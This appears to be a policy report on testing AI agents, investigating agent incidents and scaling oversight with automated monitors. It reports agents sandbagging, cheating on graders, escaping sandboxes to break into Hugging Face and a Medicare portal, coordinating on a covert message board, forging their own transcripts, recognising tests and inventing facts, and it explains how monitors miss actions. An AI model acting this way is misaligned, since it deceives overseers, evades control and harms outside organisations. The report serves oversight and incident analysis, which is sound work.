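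A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so an evaluator needs a way to tell refusal from inability. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, and could read its raw reasoning. Testers need the developer's cooperation to get either the railfree version or the raw reasoning. The reasoning can also reveal sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some wrongly.

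People can help an agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. In the App Store test they stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or crashed software and once because the agent itself had lost track of where its login details were. Kapoor and colleagues recorded each case, since undocumented help would make the agent look more independent than it was.

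Everything above applies to claims about what an agent can do. To test how an agent will behave at a particular airline, the tester should keep the airline's own instructions, permissions and safeguards. Simulations by Souly and colleagues showed that one added line of instructions can sharply change an agent's behaviour, so a tester who rewrites the prompt is testing a different agent from the one the airline uses.

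### Running the test again

The same agent can do a task well in one run and badly in the next. An agent that misbehaves in one of every 100 runs on average will still complete ten runs without misbehaving about 90 percent of the time. An evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to conclude with 95 percent confidence that an agent misbehaves in less than 1 percent of runs.

Public testers have often had far less data. The fraud and leakage tests in the joint exercise ran 156 tasks once for each combination of model and language, so a gap of two percentage points equalled about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

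Repeating a test also helps only if the runs are independent. Between runs, the tester has to restore the test environment and remove anything the agent left outside it. Otherwise, later agents may find and use what earlier ones left, as they did in UK AISI's July tests.

### Reading the transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues searched published evaluations for examples of problems that a score alone can hide. Agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in online blogs, and coding agents took the solution from later entries in the project's history. In some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failures. Some customer-service agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount.

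Their work on τ-Bench Airline shows that reading transcripts can reveal differences between agents that a corrected score misses. They took 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and looked for cases where the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about equally on reliability, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

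The App Store test succeeded by its own measure, since Apple published the app. But the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. It had asked for help with its login details, so it was able to ask for help. Nobody noticed the invented number until the researchers reviewed the logs. Apple's reviewers let it through, and they also passed an app with a sound switch that does nothing.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read an agent's logs rather than rely on outcomes alone, even when a benchmark is well built, because testers cannot foresee every shortcut and a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. A shortcut that works in the test may fail, or do damage, in a real booking system. Their argument seems right for agents with write access, though much of the work they cite comes from the same group of researchers.

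A more practical objection is that transcripts are expensive to read. Those of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so testers use other language models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. In the joint exercise, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and people checked their judgments. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that people disagreed with one model about 23 percent of the time on average and with the other about 28 percent. When they disagreed, the model was usually too lenient. In one case, a model classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a model noted that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded the agent's response as an outright refusal.

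These were models from 2025, and newer ones may well judge better. Human readers are also an imperfect standard, since annotators sometimes disagreed about the same transcript. Kirgis and colleagues propose a remedy that would work for any judge. The tester reads examples, turns a broad question such as "did the agent cheat?" into written criteria, and has people label a fresh set of transcripts to see how often the judge is right. How accurate the judge must be depends on the claim. In a search for cases where an agent deletes a database, for example, the priority should be to avoid missing any, because people can easily dismiss false alarms.

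Software can help evaluators handle the volume of logs. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that scans the logs of agents and their sub-agents and turns the results into tables and reports. Regenerating a report with excerpts still requires the source transcripts, so a public body that receives only a developer's summary cannot check the summary this way.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

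METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It had trouble doing this for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task rules out, to get a better result. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

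| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Beating the test is as good as doing the task |

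METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as a success. METR based its overall judgement, that the model was not far beyond its rivals, on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

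It makes sense for a firm that wants to delegate honest work to count cheating as failure. A security agency may care a lot that the model can find and exploit a hidden flaw, but it should test that ability directly rather than infer it from a time horizon for software tasks. In either case, the evaluator should report the rate of cheating separately, along with the instructions the model received. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

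Less dramatic scoring choices can also mislead. In the joint exercise's tests on fraud and leakage, the two agents behaved acceptably in about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average. But for some harmless tasks, the scoring rules counted a technical failure, such as failing to call a tool, as unacceptable behaviour. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. The pass rates therefore don't distinguish unsafe behaviour from technical failure, and a regulator would want separate figures for each.

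### What three successes in ten can show

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. UK AISI had previously reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview also completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that the newer Mythos Preview is twice as good as the earlier one.

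A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved such a result. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of runs. With a success rate p in n runs, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the part before the ± sign is 0.492 and the part after it is 0.343. Their difference and sum, each divided by 1.384, give an interval from 11 to 60 percent. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 31 to 83 percent.

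The intervals overlap widely, but that alone does not rule out a real difference. A direct comparison using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The runs therefore do not establish either that one model is better or that the two are equal. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, a tester would need roughly 40 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

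UK AISI has other evidence that the newer version improved. The newer version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. A tester also learns more from the number of steps completed than from a pass or fail. The earlier version averaged 22 of 32 steps on "The Last Ones", including the runs it did not finish.

The Wilson interval is also useful when a test finds no failures. If an agent fails in 0 of 10 runs, the Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 28 percent. The usual textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten runs are enough to prove the agent never fails.

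An interval of this kind doesn't account for a faulty task, a budget that is too small or a badly chosen scaffold. It also doesn't show how the models would perform on other networks. Both ranges imitate small, undefended company networks that the attacker has already entered. A report should therefore give the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the budget, the safeguards in place, the number of runs and any runs left out, so that others can see what the interval doesn't account for.

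### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. In the joint exercise, an agent helped create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, but also wrote that such simulations should be used responsibly. The testers found at least seven runs in English in which an agent seemed to recognise that its environment was simulated. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment.

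Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent's awareness of being tested undermines some tests more than others. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. But an agent that behaves well may have done so because it thought someone was watching. A failed test of ability is also open to doubt, because models have considered deliberately underperforming. And bad behaviour in a simulation may overstate the danger if the agent thought the victims were part of a game.

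The results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard a pass can be to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet Astra attacked outside projects in 29 percent of runs in the simulation by Souly and colleagues. The two percentages can't show why Astra's results differed. The difference between the scenarios may be the whole explanation, but Astra may also have recognised one test more readily than the other, or learned to behave well in situations that resemble OpenAI's.

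Testers can reduce the problem by making tools and tasks more realistic, and by checking whether agents that mention a test behave differently from those that don't. This check detects only awareness that a model writes down. Kapoor and colleagues instead told their agent about the test, partly because they think it is becoming impractical to hide a test from capable models. But telling the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it may have led it to invent the phone number.

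METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, a traditional test before release cannot show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. If a booking agent is already in use, the airline can also compare the agent's conduct in the test with records of real customers.

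## What does it take to investigate an agent incident?

An investigator starts work after an agent has done something nobody wanted. Unlike an evaluator, who can decide in advance what to record, the investigator has to work with whatever records survive. They need to establish what the agent did, what people had told and allowed it to do, which component contributed, and whether the incident could happen again.

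Even a simple error like the false departure time in the airline test can have more than one possible cause. The model may have misread the search result, but in a live system the scaffold might also have garbled the result before the model received it. A misreading calls for a different model or better instructions, while a garbled result calls for a software repair. An investigator can tell which happened only if somebody logged both what the search tool sent and what the model received.

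### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are problems in an agent's training, standing instructions or scaffold, and they are present wherever the agent is used. Contextual factors are specific to a particular task. For example, a support agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term for observable mistakes, without claiming that an agent thinks as a person does.

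An incident usually has more than one kind of cause. If an instruction planted on a website makes an airline's agent leak a customer's details, the planted text is a contextual factor, and the scaffold's failure to filter it out is a system factor. The airline could block the website, and the developer could improve the filter.

The table below arranges the main records that Ezell and colleagues recommend by the question they help to answer.

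| Question | Records | Who is likely to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Inputs, actions and outputs with times; the state of each tool before and after | Deployer, developer and the owners of the tools |
| What had people told and allowed it to do? | Standing instructions, the user's request, tools, permissions and logins | Deployer and developer |
| Which component contributed? | Separate logs for the model and the scaffold, the model's written reasoning, tool errors, a log of recent changes | Split between several companies |
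| Could it happen again? | The exact version and settings, and access to the model and scaffold to repeat the run | Mostly the developer |

The model's written reasoning is especially useful because it can reveal causes of all three kinds. It may contain a false assumption or openly state a plan. But it does not always match the process that produced the action, so an investigator should check it against what the agent did.

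Many of these records disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. Keeping logs longer would take more storage and reduce privacy somewhat, but a customer may take more than a month to notice that a refund went to the wrong card.

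Public sources rarely provide the logs an investigator needs. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) describes each product under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. An investigator could use an entry to learn how a product is supposed to work, but more than half of the safety fields are blank, and even a complete entry wouldn't record what the product did on a given day. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs.

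Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the model mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognised that it came from an outsider and obeyed anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but people outside the company could not judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

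### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The fullest public investigation so far is of the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are computer environments cut off from the internet and from each other. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

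OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published an account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the outside one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents found and used a shared message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal OpenAI service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

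The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received the contents of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. A public body doing the same work at list prices would spend nearly $70,000 a day on computing alone.

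The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, so they needed a way to find out what was missing. On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

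When Wijk and colleagues repeated the check on the larger set, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in that set, though not always to the exact action. They conclude that these agents produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the lower bound of a Wilson interval for 99 in 100 is just below 95 percent. Many transcripts were also incomplete, some because the agent's computing environment had been reset and others apparently because they had been cut off early.

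The additional transcripts broadened the investigation's coverage and changed its findings. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records. A public investigator who accepted only the first batch of files would have missed this.

### When the transcript is false

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain steps where the agent appeared to run one command but a different one ran. The agents had developed this method to deceive an automated grader. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler ones, because a good forgery would be hard to see in the transcript.

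OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if graders and monitors read logs separate from these transcripts, but neither account explains the difference.

An investigator should compare the agent's transcript with a record that the agent could not have changed, such as network logs or the logs of the system it contacted. This is ordinary practice in computer forensics, but it may be new to a specialist who has only tested language models. Forensic analysts, in turn, may be unfamiliar with agents' reasoning.

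The investigation also took some data engineering. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent read the clock. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They needed these estimates to establish which agent discovered something and which ones copied it.

Three people can't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to analyst agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analyst agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private project under a harmless description, but the analyst agent's summary did not make clear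 that this was malicious and deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand but say they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts. They also could not rule out that the model had lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Having a different model check the analysis would have been a sensible precaution, though two models can miss the same things. Even so, they judge that the investigation would have been infeasible in the available time without AI, and the volume of material supports that judgment.

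### What the agents were after

The instructions clearly required each agent to break into a target program using one specified flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI's set-up had no such grader, so the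 agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for prevention. Moving solutions out of reach would do little to stop agents that already have the answers, but removing impossible tasks would take away much of the reason to cheat.

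The outside investigators have the better evidence, but it is weaker than their conclusion suggests. An analysis agent reviewed the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the grader as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives are often hard to separate.

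Readers of OpenAI's account have no way to check its view of the motive. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the account contains essentially none of the models' own words. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 and had them paraphrase others. They say they have disclosed any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

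### The warnings inside OpenAI

The three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework all concern the agent and its immediate surroundings. Aviation investigators use a scheme that also covers supervision and organisational practices. OpenAI's chronology suggests that agent investigators need those categories too.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had created a new message board.

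According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Responders had connected the board to the test on 27 June, but the company did not get this information to the people who decided to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handled them. It also concludes that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in security, safety, alignment and model training, each of whom may see only part of the pattern.

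Nobody outside OpenAI has examined these decisions. The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents and the benchmark between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how good its own investigation was. A public investigator with legal powers could ask the on-call staff what they saw on 27 June and whom they told, which can't be learned from the message board.

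### Whether it could happen again

In one sense, the incident has already happened again. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the first message board, but agents still had tasks they could not solve and a service they could misuse. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator control of the rebuilt service. An investigator who blamed one model would have expected the problem to end when OpenAI shut that model down.

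OpenAI has tested one possible remedy, which is to run the models with the scaffold and standing instructions of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, this reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging for customers but less relevant to the research environment where the attack happened, which ran without such safeguards.

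OpenAI also looked for causes in the research model's training. It found that the model had sometimes been rewarded after tampering with its surroundings to complete a task, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. This may be the most important cause, but only OpenAI has examined it, because the outside investigators' agreement did not cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for investigations into how an agent's motives arise from its training.

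The outside investigators could not run the research model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system but prevents anyone from repeating the events under controlled conditions. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure on-site access in serious cases. A regulator that wants such access should ask the developer early to preserve a working copy of the model and the exact scaffold and settings.

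### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

OpenAI agents gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The government could have found out sooner only from the portal's own logs.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without access to the agents' transcripts or reasoning. OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved four days after the disclosure. An agency can likewise discover an intrusion from its own records alone, although it may not learn from them who or what was responsible.

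Which logs are useful depends on how the intruder got in. Login records can reveal a stolen password, for example when an account connects from an unfamiliar place or at an unusual hour. If the intruder exploited a flaw in the website, the traces are more likely to be in server request logs, error messages, or unusually large database queries. An agency also needs a log of outgoing connections to see whether data left the system. It should store copies of its logs where an intruder who controls the server can't edit them.

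An agency also has to keep its logs long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days, the entries for 18 June are gone by 18 July, before OpenAI knew anything. Even if it kept them for 60 days, they would have been gone before 10 September.

Investigating an agent incident takes mostly conventional skills. Someone has to know what normal traffic looks like, write rules that flag departures from it, and have time to follow them up. Knowing how agents work helps in interpreting the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials belonging to several of its users and routed some of their activity through a customer of another company. An analyst who expects a single intruder might treat such traces as unrelated events, when they actually come from many agents that share what they find.

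Investigators usually need evidence from a second organisation to identify the source of an incident. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it did not know about its own role. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A government could ask the large developers to maintain a contact point that checks such details on request. An agency that had spotted a strange login in June could then have sent the details to each developer and asked whether one of its agents was responsible.

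The Hugging Face investigations were not designed to uncover this case. The period OpenAI set for the outside investigators began eight days after the Medicare access, and their agreement excluded attacks on unrelated targets. OpenAI's table of key events leading up to the Hugging Face attack has no entry between 17 and 26 June. A parliamentary inquiry could establish from OpenAI's account when the company learned of the access, but it would need the portal's logs and the agency's staff to explain why the agency had not noticed.

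### Proving the causal link

The duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act depends on a causal link between the system and the incident. For high-risk systems, Article 73, as adopted in 2024, also accepts a reasonable likelihood of a link, and the provider must in any case report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code of practice that asked them for the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. At the time, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

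The Hugging Face attack shows that "causal link" can refer to whether a company's agents took part in an incident or to why they did it. OpenAI established involvement within about a day of its alert on 19 July by matching credentials and server names. Explaining why the agents did it took five more weeks, and the two published accounts still differ on the motive.

Under a common legal test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test does not single out one cause of the attack, because many factors may meet it. The attack might not have happened without the impossible tasks, the persistent model, the flaws in the internal service, the messages from other agents, or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. It also depended on passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed and on weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and none of these factors was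 enough on its own.

This case was easy in one respect, because OpenAI controlled the models, the scaffold and the test environment. If the airline's agent sent a refund to a stranger, the companies that supplied the model, the scaffold and the payment tool could each check their own logs and truthfully report that their component worked as designed. The "reasonable likelihood" standard requires less than proof, but a company that sees only its own logs may still be unable to tell whether the standard has been met.

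A duty to report would work better if it applied to a company just because its system took part in a serious incident. The company would have to notify the authority and preserve its records, and leave the explanation for later. The authority could then collect the logs from every company involved. To match a payment to the message that prompted it, an investigator would need those logs to share time stamps and an identifier for each session, both of which Ezell and colleagues recommend.

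The main objection is that an authority could receive more reports than its staff can read. If agents carry out a large share of routine transactions, they will be involved in many incidents that they did nothing to cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open question. Requiring a brief notice for every serious incident and a full investigation for only a few would reduce the burden. But the authority would have to choose which incidents to investigate, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse incidents in depth.

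A duty to report only serious incidents also leaves out near misses. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly do so. When OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, Hugging Face had not yet been attacked and there was no serious harm to report. An authority that received only reports of harm would have heard about the board only after the break-in.

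## How can oversight keep up with millions of agent actions?

Catching something like OpenAI's message board before it leads to harm requires watching agents while they work. Having a person approve each step may work when one user is watching one agent, but companies now run agents by the thousand, and monitors do most of the watching. These are automated systems, often other AI models, that check agents' actions and flag suspicious ones.

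### What happens when people approve every step

Until August 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object to some things. By June about half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

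Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 testers work in a coding environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Their refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

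Anthropic was about to make this monitor the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer on a live system might take more care than they did. But the stakes were equally low early and late in a session, so the low stakes don't explain the decline.

Even attentive reviewers could not keep up with the number of decisions agents make. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing a billion would take 2.8 million hours, which is full-time work for about 22,000 people, each reviewing for six hours a day on 21 days of the month.

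Agents also stop less often for people to check their work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Reed and colleagues warn that people who keep the final say may end up rubber-stamping what an AI system suggests, and they expect firms to counter this with training and better processes. Training people out of this habit would be hard if their attention fades within a single session.

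### The layers that replace approval

Limits on permissions come first because nobody has to review an action that an agent cannot take. Under Claude Code's fixed rules, its monitor is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to run it personally or leave the monitored mode. Limits are predictable and take little effort to enforce, but they are coarse. For example, a booking agent that may issue refunds of up to $200 can still send $150 to the wrong person.

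Monitors check the actions that the limits allow. In Claude Code, one check scans incoming material, such as web pages, for planted instructions and adds a warning. Another examines what the agent is about to do. When this second check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks its user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. A false alarm therefore often makes the agent try again without involving a person.

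In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The monitor detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could not easily have caught it, because users sometimes do want an administrator's role.

Some monitors review longer stretches of activity after the event. They can find problems that build up slowly or across several agents, but too late to prevent the first harmful step. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action on the internal platform before it takes effect, and a second system analyses activity afterwards.

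In risk-based sampling, people also read some of the actions that no monitor flagged, choosing more from dangerous categories such as payments and deletions. A deployer that reads only flagged actions won't find out what its monitor misses.

Finally, the most serious cases go to a person. At Anthropic, the after-the-event system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or roughly one in 2,000, reach a human. Oversight therefore depends on how well software ranks the flagged transcripts and on what people do with the alerts they receive. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue.

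### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It will flag 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, those 1,009 flags take about 84 hours to review, a day's work for 14 people who each review for six hours.

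Only one flag in 112 marks a harmful action, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99.9 percent of harmless ones. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than real ones. Halving the false-positive rate would save about 42 hours of review a day, while catching all harmful actions instead of 90 percent of them would add only five minutes.

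Each reviewer would read 72 flags a day and see a real one on about two days in three, which could easily cause approval fatigue. Reviewers whose only job is to study flags for five minutes each should do better than testers who want to get back to coding. But if they recognised only half of the real cases flagged, the company would catch 4.5 out of 10 harmful actions while reporting that its monitor has 90 percent recall.

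A second filter can cut the workload. Suppose it checks only the flagged actions, clears 95 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly clears 10 percent of the real cases.

| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that reach a reviewer, per day | 9 of 10 | 8.1 of 10 |
| Harmless actions that reach a reviewer, per day | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Review time per day | 84 hours | 5 hours |
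| Reviewers needed | 14 | 1 |
| Harmful actions missed per year | About 365 | About 690 |

The recall of two filters in sequence is the product of their separate recalls, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as long as the tester measures the second filter's recall on cases the first one flagged. The company needs 13 fewer reviewers but misses nearly one more harmful action a day. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical harm is a misquoted baggage rule, but not if it is a leaked file of passport numbers.

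A designer can recover some recall by making the first filter stricter and using the second to clear false alarms. Claude Code's monitor works this way. Its fast first stage wrongly blocks about 8.5 percent of harmless actions in real use, according to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, a guide to the product. For both stages together, Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's figure of 0.4 percent. In the worked example, that would reduce false alarms from 85,000 a day to 4,000. Reviewing 4,000 would still take 56 people, so it matters that the agent can try another route before a person has to review the blocked action. The two stages together also missed 17 percent of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted.

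### How many unflagged actions someone has to read

A company may want to claim that its agents do harm in fewer than one action in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen actions include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support the company's claim, someone has to read about 300,000 random actions and find no harmful ones.

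Reviewing 300,000 actions at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 300 working days for the 14 reviewers. The company in the example would also probably fail the test. Its true rate of harmful actions is exactly one in 100,000, so a sample of 300,000 would contain about three on average, and only about 5 percent of such samples would contain none.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. A reader who notices half of them needs 600,000 clean actions to support the same claim. Finally, the rule assumes that the actions are independent. An agent that goes wrong often does so over many steps, so 300,000 actions from a few hundred sessions are much weaker evidence than 300,000 actions that each come from a different session.

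Concentrating on risky actions makes the job more manageable. Suppose that 20,000 of the daily million actions move money, delete records or send data outside the company. If a random sample of 30,000 from this group, drawn over several days, contains no harmful actions, it supports a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful, or fewer than two a day. Reading this sample takes a tenth of the work of reading the full sample, which could only support a claim of fewer than ten a day. But it doesn't cover the other 980,000 actions, so the company should still read a few of those to check that it has sorted them correctly.

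### Can one AI model guard another?

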